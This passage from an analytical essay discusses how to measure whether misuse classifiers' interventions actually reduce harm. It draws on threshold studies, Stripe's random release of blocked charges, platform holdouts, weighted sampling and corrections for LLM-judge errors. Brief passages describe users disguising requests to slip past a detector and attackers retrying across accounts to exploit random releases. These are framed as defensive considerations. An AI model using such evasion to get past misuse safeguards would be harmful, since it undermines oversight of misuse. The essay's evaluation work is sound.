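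As at Twitter, to find out how much of the effect is real, annotators would need to label a random sample of later comments from both sides of the threshold, including comments Facebook removed. The researchers could then rerun the same analysis using the annotators' count of violations instead of Facebook's interventions. If violations per comment fell as much as interventions per comment, users had changed their behavior, but if violations stayed level, the fall in interventions per comment came from a change in what Facebook caught.

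Such a check is feasible for a large platform, though even a simple comparison would need roughly 10,000 comments from each side of the threshold to detect a fall from 1.8% to 1.3%, and the fuzzy design would need more.

The annotators should not see the scores or who was warned, because knowing what a classifier decided can sway people. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a system that marks possibly damaging edits on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Human editors were more likely to undo an edit that scored just above a flagging threshold than a similar one just below it, so their decisions were partly a response to the flag. Other editors later reversed those decisions less often when the edit had been flagged. That is some evidence that the flags led to better decisions, although the other editors may have seen the flags too.

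Some threshold studies measure outcomes that the score does not produce, so they avoid the scoring problem in the Facebook study. On the social network X, a note correcting a misleading post appears once the note's helpfulness score reaches 0.4. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that displaying notes led users to delete their posts. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no clear jump in reposts or likes at the threshold.

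Hospitals offer a closer parallel to a misuse classifier. At Stanford Hospital, an AI model scores how likely patients are to deteriorate and alerts a patient's nurse and doctor when the score reaches 65 out of 100. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the alerts using hospital events instead of later scores. The combined rate of emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests fell by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1).

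The staff who received the alerts also helped decide whether to make an emergency call or transfer the patient, so part of the fall could reflect different decisions about equally sick patients. Deaths don't have that problem, but the estimated change in deaths was a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6. The study also used each patient's maximum score, a practice that Hait examines without reassessing the study's result. Gallo and colleagues acknowledge the risk and found no sign that the alerts had shifted the scores near the threshold.

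### Speeding at the cameras and crashes elsewhere

The comparison most like the one Facebook needs comes from Bogotá, where speed cameras both trigger tickets and record later speeding. Drivers know where the cameras are, so they can slow down near them and speed elsewhere. Most tickets go to vehicles above a secret speed somewhat higher than the posted limit. Ferro (2026), in *Behavioral responses to fines*, compared vehicles just above and below that speed, where the chance of a ticket jumps by about 27 percentage points.

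A ticket reduced by 77% the chance that a camera would catch the vehicle speeding moderately in the next six months. Ferro also checked crashes anywhere in the city, which the cameras don't record, and estimated a change of −0.14 percentage points from a base of 3.6%.

This looks like an effect that exists only in what the detector measures, but the crash estimate is too imprecise to show that. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2.7 percentage points to a rise of about 2.4, so tickets could have cut crashes by half or increased them by half. Ferro argues that the study would have detected a large effect, but it would have detected only a very large one. When Ferro splits the sample by vehicle price, tickets appear to cut crashes among more expensive vehicles by 3.9 points, even though only 1.5% of the unticketed vehicles in that group crashed. Motorcycles, which crashed about six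 times as often as cars, were also less common just above the secret threshold, so Ferro has to adjust for the difference.

An outcome can also be too narrow even when the cameras record every passing car. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) followed more than a million cars using speed cameras that logged every trip past them, not only offenses. After a ticket, the speeding rate fell by a third and the rate of repeat offenses fell by 70%. Both figures come from the same cameras, but measuring repeat offenses instead of speeding makes the effect look more than twice as large.

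## Releasing a random share of flagged cases

Threshold studies are limited to borderline cases because companies usually treat nearly everything that scores far above the threshold. To learn about the higher-scoring cases, a company can let a few of them through at random and see what happens. The payment company Stripe has used this method on card fraud, where it works unusually well.

### Letting through 5% of blocked charges

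Stripe's fraud detector, Radar, scores every payment and blocks the riskiest. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, Manapat describes what can happen when engineers retrain such a detector a year after launch. They use the same method and the same amount of data, but the new model performs much worse in testing. Manapat's explanation is that the old model has changed the data. Nobody observes whether a blocked charge would have turned out to be fraudulent, so much of the fraud is missing from the records. Senthil Nathan, in another Stripe talk, *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, says new models would then "forget" how to detect it.

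Suppose Stripe's Radar would block every charge that scores above 50 out of 100. Stripe lets a random 5% of these charges through and waits to see which ones cardholders dispute. Each released charge then counts as 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 charges, because it represents itself and 19 that stayed blocked.

Manapat illustrates this with a million invented charges, of which 100,000 score above 50. Stripe releases 5,000 of those, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Each released charge has a weight of 20 because Stripe releases one in 20, which gives an estimated 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through as usual, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

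Real fraud is much rarer, at about 1 in 1,000 payments according to Stripe's *How we built it*, which also reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Stripe could not have got the second figure from ordinary dispute records, because blocked payments never go through and so are never disputed. These rates imply about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongly blocked payments per million. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

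### Release probabilities that fall as the score rises

Releasing 5% of flagged charges at every score wastes money on charges that are almost certainly fraudulent. The outcome of a charge that scores 51 is more informative than the outcome of one that scores 100, because it is harder to predict. Manapat therefore recommends releasing many charges just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. If the risk team allows $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses, most of it should go to charges near the threshold.

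Each released charge now gets its own weight, 1 divided by its chance of release. Manapat's small example has these four charges with known outcomes:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraud |

Another charge, with a score of 55, had a 0.3 chance of release but stayed blocked, so it drops out of the calculation.

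Under the rule "block above 50", the charges above the threshold have a total weight of 9, and fraud accounts for 5 of it. Precision is 5/9. The total weight of fraud is 6, including the missed charge at 45, so recall is 5/6. The same four charges can also test other rules:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Block above 40 | 6/10 | 6/6 |
| Block above 50 | 5/9 | 5/6 |
| Block above 62 | 5/5 | 5/6 |

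Raising the threshold to 62 would catch as much fraud as before without blocking the legitimate charge. Randomly releasing some flagged charges provides the records needed to test a looser rule like this one. The same records can be used to test any number of candidate models, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

For this to work, every charge must have some chance of release. The system must also record that chance, the charge's score, what the original rule would have done and what actually happened.

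### What large weights cost

When Stripe began tracking precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the estimates varied widely. A charge that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being released counts as 10,000 charges, so the estimates changed sharply whenever one entered or left the window.

The arithmetic shows why. If p is the chance of release, a fraudulent charge adds 1/p to the estimated total when it gets through and nothing when it doesn't. Its average contribution is 1, which is correct, but the variance is:

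variance = (1 − p) ÷ p

Each fraud adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated number of frauds, where p is its chance of release. This is 19 when p is 5% and 9,999 when p is one in 10,000. In the example with 80,000 frauds and a uniform 5% release, the standard error is about 1,200, and the estimated recall is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. But if 10,000 of the frauds score near 100 and each has a one in 10,000 chance of release, there is a 37% chance that none is released and the estimate for this group is zero, a 37% chance that the estimate is exactly right, and a 26% chance that it is at least twice the true number.

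Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty with bootstrapping, which means redrawing the recorded charges at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Bootstrapping can't measure the uncertainty from a group that is missing from the records. If none of the 10,000 got through, every redraw would contain none of them either, and the estimate would look more precise than it is. A safer schedule would keep the lowest release probability high enough to let several charges from every score range through in each window.

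The calculation also assumes that each release is independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole payment session. An AI service would need to randomize users or whole conversations, since people often rephrase a request after a refusal.

### Why fraud is the favorable case

Stripe's method depends on cardholders disputing charges without knowing Radar's scores. Those scores were used to choose which charges to block, but not to decide which of the released charges were fraudulent.

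Disputes can arrive weeks or months after the payment, so Manapat waits 60 days before using the data. They are also imperfect labels, because some cardholders overlook a small charge and others may dispute a purchase they made. Senthil Nathan adds that merchants sometimes regard a charge as fraud when it isn't, so even the definition of fraud has to be agreed on. But these errors have little to do with the wording or patterns that Radar detects, and releasing a charge at random gives the cardholder no reason to behave differently.

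The harm is also mostly financial, which means that a company can set a limit on it and repay whoever bears the loss.

An AI service rarely has any of this. Someone who loses money to a phishing email doesn't know which chatbot helped write it and can't report the conversation.

Even for fraud, random release measures only part of what blocking achieves. It estimates what would have happened to charges that people attempted knowing that Stripe blocks most fraud. If Stripe stopped blocking, more criminals would presumably try their cards there, and a 5% release can't show how many. The estimate of prevented fraud is therefore probably too low.

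### How lenders learn about the applicants they reject

Lenders have the same missing outcomes as Stripe, and for decades they have tried to calculate them, a practice they call reject inference. A simple version assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as accepted applicants with similar scores. David Hand and William Henley concluded in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) that knowing the rejected applicants' characteristics cannot help without further assumptions.

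A few lenders have tested those assumptions by approving some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,967 such loans from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted normally. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so if these rates were typical, between 73% and 84% of the applicants it rejected would have fallen that far behind, and the rest would have repaid.

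The random loans showed that the usual evaluation, which uses only accepted loans, was misleading. Kozodoi and colleagues found that its estimates of a scoring model's accuracy were typically off by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reduced the error to 0.01 by filling in the rejected applicants' outcomes. For each applicant, they drew a random outcome using the default probability from an existing scoring model. They then calculated the new model's accuracy, repeated the process many times and averaged the results.

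That procedure comes close to using the same classifier to trigger an intervention and to measure its effect, because a lender's own scores replace the missing labels. It worked at Monedo because the old scores were good enough, but Monedo could only know that from the loans it had approved at random.

Reject inference helped less with training than with evaluation. The best method raised the model's accuracy from 0.798 to 0.817, while labeling every rejected applicant as bad lowered it to 0.668. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training was worth about $3 per loan and better evaluation about $29, for loans averaging $375 with half the money lost on default.

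Lenders can also make the experiment cheaper. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, propose limiting both how often a lender approves applicants it would normally reject and how far below the threshold those applicants can score. They prove that this can still correct biased estimates under certain assumptions about how scores are distributed. The lender can also offer a small loan instead of a large one. This costs less if the borrower defaults, but repayment is weaker evidence, because someone who repays a small loan may still default on a larger one.

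### Judging a detector while the intervention runs

Blocking removes the outcome, and even a milder intervention can change it. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, a nurse phones the patient, and the patient recovers at home. The records show a false alarm, even if the patient would have been readmitted without the call. The same problem arises if a misuse detector triggers a warning that persuades someone to abandon a fraud.

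*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) considers how to evaluate a model that predicts hospital readmissions when the hospital has randomly assigned calls meant to prevent them. The standard approach uses only the patients who got no call, which is unbiased but discards much of the data. Averaging the model's accuracy in the two groups uses every patient but is biased. It can favor the worse of two models if the better one gives higher scores to the patients whom calls help most, because the readmissions that the calls prevent then look like false alarms.

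Chen and colleagues' alternative reweights the treated patients in two ways to resemble what would have happened without calls. One uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without a call. A patient with a 30% risk then counts as 0.3 of a readmission and 0.7 of a non-readmission. The other adds the call's estimated effect back to each treated patient's observed outcome. If a call lowers someone's risk from 30% to 20%, the calculation adds 0.1 of a readmission. They average the two results and combine them with the control group's.

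Researchers tried this in a trial of 1,518 patients at Michigan Medicine, which wanted to know whether a newer risk model from the software company Epic was better than its existing index. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, they needed over 1,000 patients, including 423 controls, when they used only the control group, but 200 patients when they used reweighting.

The size of that gain is a reason for some caution. Even if all 200 patients had gone without a call, the hospital would have had fewer than half of the 423 untreated outcomes that the standard method required. Part of the gain must therefore come from replacing actual outcomes with smoother estimates, and that part depends on the estimates being good, which Chen and colleagues recommend checking first. Their method also needs a randomized trial and correctly recorded outcomes. If a service's only record of harm comes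 from its misuse detector, reweighting will reproduce the detector's errors.

### Withheld safeguards at Meta and TikTok

Most public accounts of safety holdouts come from social platforms. Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, says the company delays enforcement on a small share of rule-breaking content to measure what enforcement achieves. The company acts on this content within 28 days, and it never delays action on severe violations, such as images of child exploitation. An undated version of the page gives a limit of 7 days, so Meta has changed the limit.

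Posts probably get most of their views in the first few days, and for people who see them then, a 28-day delay is much the same as no enforcement.

TikTok's experience shows how badly a holdout can go wrong. In 2021 it changed its algorithm to stop showing people long runs of videos on the same harmful subject, but withheld the change from about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok was testing whether the safeguard reduced the time people spent on the app.

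*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old in the control group who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's internal review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, and that 73% of them had themes of sadness or personal struggle. According to the review, the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". Nobody can know from one case whether the protections would have changed what happened.

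Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, dates the review to March 2023 and says it recommended shrinking the group to below 1%. That implies the holdout was still running about two years after it began. New York's attorney general has since added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok. The company denies that its tests make the platform less safe, calls this one routine and says it has changed how it runs such tests. The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026) reports that the New York lawsuit also alleges TikTok ran "placebo" experiments on young people who had tried to turn on a safety feature.

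The 2021 experiment would have been easier to defend if TikTok had been trying to find out whether the safeguard protected people. The control group was also more than a hundred times as large as the one in Twitter's experiment on offensive replies. A large group helps to detect a tiny change in time spent on an app, but that is a poor reason to leave millions of people, including children, without the safeguard for so long.

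### Objections to holdouts, and some replies

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons why platforms find it hard to randomize moderation. Content that stays up may harm people, and malicious users could exploit the gaps. The worst harms may also be too rare to measure.

The third problem can make the first worse. Suppose one in 1,000 flagged conversations leads to severe harm, and a warning would halve that rate. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 33,000 held-out conversations, which would take the imagined service about five years if it held out 130 of its 1,300 flagged conversations each week. About 33 severe harms would occur in the holdout, half of which the warning would have prevented, so the experiment is unlikely to be approved.

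Holdouts are much easier to justify for mild interventions such as warnings. Users can continue past a warning, so withholding it doesn't let them do anything they couldn't do otherwise. The service can keep blocking the most dangerous requests for everyone and test only the warning. If no one knows whether the warning helps or backfires, the users who don't see it may be no worse off.

Attackers have little to gain from a missing warning, but they could exploit random exceptions to blocking. If the service releases 5% of flagged messages and chooses at random each time, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. Choosing once per user prevents this, although an attacker could still open new accounts and would need about 20 on average to find one that gets through. The service could make that harder by treating near-identical requests the same way across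 accounts.

A service can limit the harm by randomizing only near the threshold, as Yang and colleagues suggest for loans. It might release some conversations that score between 0.90 and 0.92 and none that score higher. This gives a randomized comparison across that range, but it provides little evidence about the intervention's effect at 0.99.

A staggered launch avoids permanently excluding anyone. If engineers plan to introduce a warning over five weeks anyway, they can choose at random which fifth of users gets it each week, and compare those who have it with those still waiting. The comparison ends when the last group gets the warning, so it can't measure effects that take months to appear.

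Another option is to give everyone some protection and compare two versions of it. *In Suspense about Suspensions* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes an experiment that assigned rule-breaking players to longer or shorter suspensions. The extra effect of a longer suspension faded over time but lasted at least three weeks, and it was greater for first-time offenders. Such an experiment can show that one version is better, but not how much either achieves compared with doing nothing.

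### Recording what would have triggered

These comparisons are easier to interpret if the detector runs the same way on both groups and records every case in which it would have triggered the intervention. Otherwise the analyst knows which users got a warning but not which control users would have gotten one. Comparing warned users with the whole control group would bring back selection bias, because the detector selected only the warned users.

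Comparing everyone in both groups instead would dilute the effect. Suppose 1% of users trigger a warning, and the warning reduces their later harmful conversations from 0.50 to 0.40 per user. Averaged over all users, the difference is 0.001, and the other 99% add noise but no information about the warning.

A log of would-be triggers lets the analyst pick out the relevant 1% in each group. As in threshold studies, only the first trigger should decide who is included. Twitter followed this rule by enrolling people at their first qualifying reply. The log should also record later would-be triggers, but the analyst should treat them as outcomes and not use them to choose who to compare.

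### Harms that rule out a holdout

Some interventions should have no holdout, because releasing even one item could do irreversible harm to people who never agreed to take part. Meta's exemption for child exploitation is the clearest example, since every extra view of an abusive image harms the child again. The same reasoning applies to serious help with biological weapons and to credible plans to kill someone. A service should also be very reluctant to withhold crisis help from someone who appears to be in immediate danger, even if the help is only a banner with phone numbers.

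An AI company can still check whether the detector was right to block such requests. It can have experts read the requests. It can also generate the model's answers on a secure system, without sending them to users, and have the experts judge how dangerous they are. For the most hazardous subjects, even generating the answers may be unwise.

### When the same detector scores the holdout

A holdout removes selection bias but does not correct errors in scoring the outcome. Suppose Stripe had used Radar, instead of waiting for disputes, to decide which of the released charges were fraudulent. Every released charge scored above 50, so Radar would label all of them fraud, and it would label every charge below 50 legitimate. Precision and recall would both be 100%, even if Radar scored charges at random.

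With warnings, the error is harder to see because the outcome is measured in later conversations. As with Twitter's prompt, warned users may be flagged less often because they cause less harm or because they disguise their requests better. The service needs independent labels for both warned and unwarned users to tell which.

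## Measuring harm with labels the detector did not choose

A service can get independent labels for both groups of a holdout by drawing a random sample from all its traffic, flagged or not, and having people or a separate model label it. Conversations that the detector missed then have a known chance of being sampled.

### Studies that never checked their classifier

*Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), by the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, reviews research on measures against hate speech, including Twitter's prompt experiment and the Facebook threshold study. Ofcom found that most of the studies that used a hate speech classifier had not assessed its accuracy, and none of those using an off-the-shelf classifier had tested it on their own data.

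Ofcom then tested two classifiers on labeled posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. When either one flagged a post as hateful, it was right nearly four times in five. But HateXplain, an academic model, found 78% of the hateful posts, while Perspective API found 13%, a difference that measuring precision alone would have missed. HateXplain had the advantage of being trained on similar posts, so Perspective might do better on other posts.

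Perspective was also worse at recognizing hate speech against Hispanic people than against refugees. An intervention that reduced attacks on Hispanic people could therefore seem less effective than an equally good one that reduced attacks on refugees.

When recall is as low as 13%, a small change in recall can hide an effect. If hate speech fell by 20% while recall rose to just over 16%, the number of correct flags would stay the same.

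Ofcom recommends labeling a small sample by hand and reporting precision and recall. This works well when hate speech is common, but if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a small sample will contain almost no harmful ones.

### What plain random sampling costs

Suppose the imagined service wants to know whether its warnings cut harmful conversations by a quarter, from 0.1% to 0.075%. Reviewers label a random sample from the warned group and another from the control group. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the service needs:

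labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] ÷ (p0 − p1)² ≈ 220,000

Here p0 and p1 are the two prevalences. The reviewers would find about 220 harmful conversations in the control group and 165 in the warned group, and they would label nearly all of the other 440,000 "harmless". At a minute per label, the labeling would take one person about three and a half years.

Small samples may not show how common a harm is. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem at Facebook, which could get about 1,000 new labels a day for each of its hundreds of policies. Some violations were as rare as one in 100,000 items, and on many days reviewers found none. Bootstrapping a sample with no violations gives an estimate of zero with no apparent uncertainty.

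For rare violations, Facebook reported an upper bound that the true prevalence should exceed only 2.5% of the time. If a plain random sample of 1,000 items contains no violations, a standard upper limit is about 0.37%. A month's worth of labels, 30,000, would lower the limit only to about 0.012% if none were violations. Such a bound can show that a harm is rare, but it is little help in judging whether an intervention halved that harm.

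### Sampling more where the detector scores high

A team can use the detector's scores to decide where to look for harm without letting them decide what counts as harm. Pinterest does this every day. As Dobi and colleagues describe, it gives each item that anyone viewed that day a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, so items with many views or high scores enter the sample more often. The small constant keeps this chance above zero for every item, however low its score. An item with no score gets a substitute, such as the day's median. Without the constant and the substitute scores, some items could never enter the sample, and no later correction could account for them.

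A language model then labels each sampled item using its content and the written policy, not the risk score. Finally, Pinterest divides each item's views by its chance of selection, which removes the tilt toward high scores:

estimated prevalence = sum of (views ÷ chance) for sampled violating items ÷ sum of (views ÷ chance) for all sampled items

The same arithmetic works for the imagined service if each conversation counts as one view. Suppose reviewers label half of the 1,300 flagged conversations and 1% of the other 998,700. On average, they find 400 harmful conversations among the 650 flagged ones they read and 2 among the 9,987 unflagged ones. Each flagged conversation counts as 2 and each unflagged one as 100:

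(400 × 2 + 2 × 100) ÷ (650 × 2 + 9,987 × 100) = 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1%

The reviewers found 402 harmful conversations, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 11. Yet the estimate is only about twice as precise as one from a random sample, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the few harmful conversations among the unflagged ones. If reviewers had found three of those instead of two, the estimate would have been 1,100.

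Now suppose users learn to reword their requests, and the detector catches only 500 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. Reviewers then find about 250 among the flagged conversations and 5 among the unflagged ones, so they estimate 250 × 2 + 5 × 100 = 1,000 harmful conversations in total. Correct flags have fallen by 37.5%, but the estimate hasn't changed. It is less precise, because more of the harmful conversations are now unflagged, and reviewers read only one in 100 of those.

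With enough labels, this method can distinguish the three scenarios in which warnings reduced flags from 1,300 to 1,000. The table shows what reviewers would find on average if they read half of the flagged conversations and a tenth of the others, about 100,000 in each group.

| Group | Harmful, among flagged | Harmful, among unflagged | Estimated total | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
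| No warnings | 400 | 20 | 1,000 | |
| Warnings, harm unchanged | 250 | 50 | 1,000 | −190 to +190 |
| Warnings, harm down | 250 | 12 or 13 | 625 | −525 to −225 |
| Warnings, harm up | 250 | 75 | 1,250 | +35 to +465 |

The flagged conversations yield the same result in all three worlds, so only the unflagged ones distinguish them.

If recall stays at 80%, reviewers who read every flagged conversation and about 5% of the rest could detect the fall from 0.1% to 0.075% with about 55,000 labels per group. Plain random sampling requires about four times as many.

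### Pinterest's results, and what happens when scores get worse

In three policy areas at Pinterest, using the scores in sampling increased the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times, compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Dobi and colleagues can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence between two weeks with 80% power. That calculation assumes each day's errors are independent, so they treat it as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

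They also simulated what happens as the scores become less accurate. They created 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000. When they made the scores much worse at separating violations from harmless items, the violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. The intervals became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence.

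Relying too heavily on the scores can also make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised each score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as with the original scores. A few low-scoring items dominated the estimate because their weights were so large, as a single charge with a one in 10,000 chance of release could at Stripe.

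### Correcting for the labeler's own errors

The simulation used correct labels, but a real labeler makes mistakes. Suppose a language model labels the sample with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is:

90% × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%

The labeler is right about 99.9% of harmless items, yet it nearly doubles the apparent amount of harm. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true figure:

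true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate) = (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.1%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using this correction for language models that grade other models and estimating both error rates from human-labeled examples.

For rare harms, the corrected prevalence depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the true prevalence were 0.1% and the false positive rate were 0.15%, measured prevalence would be 0.24%. An analyst who thought the false positive rate was 0.1% would calculate a corrected prevalence of about 0.16%. To estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check about 96,000 harmless items.

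Dobi and colleagues therefore devote much of their validation effort to harmless items. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but they correct it when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the example above, the false positive rate is more than half of measured prevalence, so they would correct the figure. They draw the items for human validation from the same weighted sample, because a labeler may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed items than on a convenient test set.

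The correction can produce impossible estimates when there is too little validation data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated how often language models recommend titles that aren't in a catalog. For the MovieLens film catalog, one of the error rates came from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

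Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct a model's average prediction, without estimating recall or the false positive rate:

estimate = average prediction for all items + average of (human label − prediction) in a random labeled sample

Suppose the misuse detector flags 0.13% of all conversations, and the labeled sample shows that this is 0.03 percentage points too high on average. The corrected estimate is then 0.10%. It is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because a worse model gets a larger correction, but better predictions make it more precise. Mozer points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s under the name "difference estimator".

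An extension called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the predictions get. For the imagined detector, the basic method would need about 30% fewer human labels than a plain random sample, and PPI++ would need about 50% fewer. The savings are modest because the detector's errors are almost as common as harmful conversations.

If some items were more likely than others to enter the labeled sample, an analyst can still use this method by dividing each difference between label and prediction by the item's chance of selection. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tried this on news sentences, protest reports and online comments that might contain hate speech. They compared a language model's yes-or-no labels with its estimated probabilities. After correction with human labels, the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine comparisons, by 3% to 21%. Without human labels, they gave smaller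 errors in only five of the nine. A service should therefore keep the detector's scores as well as its flags, but it still needs human labels.

### A separate correction for each group

To measure an effect, the analyst must estimate the correction separately for the treated and control groups. The figures below are for the case in which warnings leave harm unchanged but make it harder to detect. They are given per million conversations, and the pooled correction is the average for two labeled samples of equal size.

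| | Flags | Truly harmful | With separate corrections | With one pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,300 − 300 = 1,000 | 1,300 − 150 = 1,150 |
| Warnings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 − 0 = 1,000 | 1,000 − 150 = 850 |
| Apparent effect | −300 | 0 | 0 | −300 |

The pooled correction lowers both figures by 150, so the false effect of −300 (the difference in average errors, δ0 − δ1) remains. Correcting each group separately removes the bias, but the service has to pay for enough human labels in each group.

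The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same weakness. Fiedler simulated a comparison between two models that truly differed by five percentage points. When the judge was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on one model gave a larger bias than no correction. Correcting each model separately with PPI++ gave much more stable results.

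Pinterest's calibration for experiments also applies one set of figures to every group, which may be why its effect estimates in the filtering experiment were larger than those from direct labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared calibration can bias some comparisons, for example if a given score indicates AI-generated content more reliably among art than among home decor. They suggest testing whether items with the same score are equally likely to belong to the category in each group. If they are not, Xu and colleagues suggest calibrating the groups separately where the data allow it.

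### Independence from the detector's blind spots

Even a labeler that isn't given the detector's scores can make the same errors as the detector. Suppose a language model finds 95% of the harmful conversations that the detector catches but only 20% of those it misses, perhaps because both were trained on the same examples. In the group without warnings, the labeler finds 760 of the 800 harmful conversations that the detector catches and 40 of the 200 it misses, for a recall of 80%.

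Now suppose warned users disguise their requests, and the detector catches 500 of 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 800. The labeler finds 475 of those 500 and 100 of the other 500, or 575 in total, down from 800. Harm appears to have fallen by 28%, although it hasn't changed. If the labeler's misses were independent of the detector's, it would still find 800.

Both kinds of labeler have 80% recall on ordinary traffic, so an accuracy test there would not distinguish them. A labeler's ability to find the harmful conversations that the detector misses matters most for measuring the effect of a warning.

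Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

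The overlap reduces what a team gains by asking several models and taking a vote. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, a common formula gives the number of independent models they are worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about two independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining their votes barely helped. Human annotators also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, but the pairs' difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

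Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used a task closer to misuse detection, in which models judged pairs of responses from a safety dataset. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60, so the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Choosing a labeler from a different company therefore gives little assurance that its errors will differ from the detector's.

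Mixing leading models with smaller open-weight ones worked better. On a general benchmark, the errors of a leading model and a smaller one had an average correlation of 0.07. On the safety pairs, adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. But on the general benchmark, the three leading models alone were more accurate than the mixture.

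Some smaller models are useless as labelers, even if their errors differ from the detector's. *aipsy-judge* (2026) screened seven open-weight models as judges of psychological safety in chatbot conversations. Three produced well-formed answers but caught at most 2% of the safety failures.

### Where shared errors may come from

Training data is one likely source of errors shared by the detector and the model that measures harm. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that language models used as judges favor models trained on data from the judge itself or a closely related model. By the same logic, if engineers train a detector on labels from one language model and then measure harm with a newer version of that model, the detector and the newer model may well miss the same harms.

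But a shared origin doesn't always cause a measurable problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed, but the judge's average error was almost the same for that model as for the other three. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of grading model. Possible explanations include shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the paper's data can't separate them.

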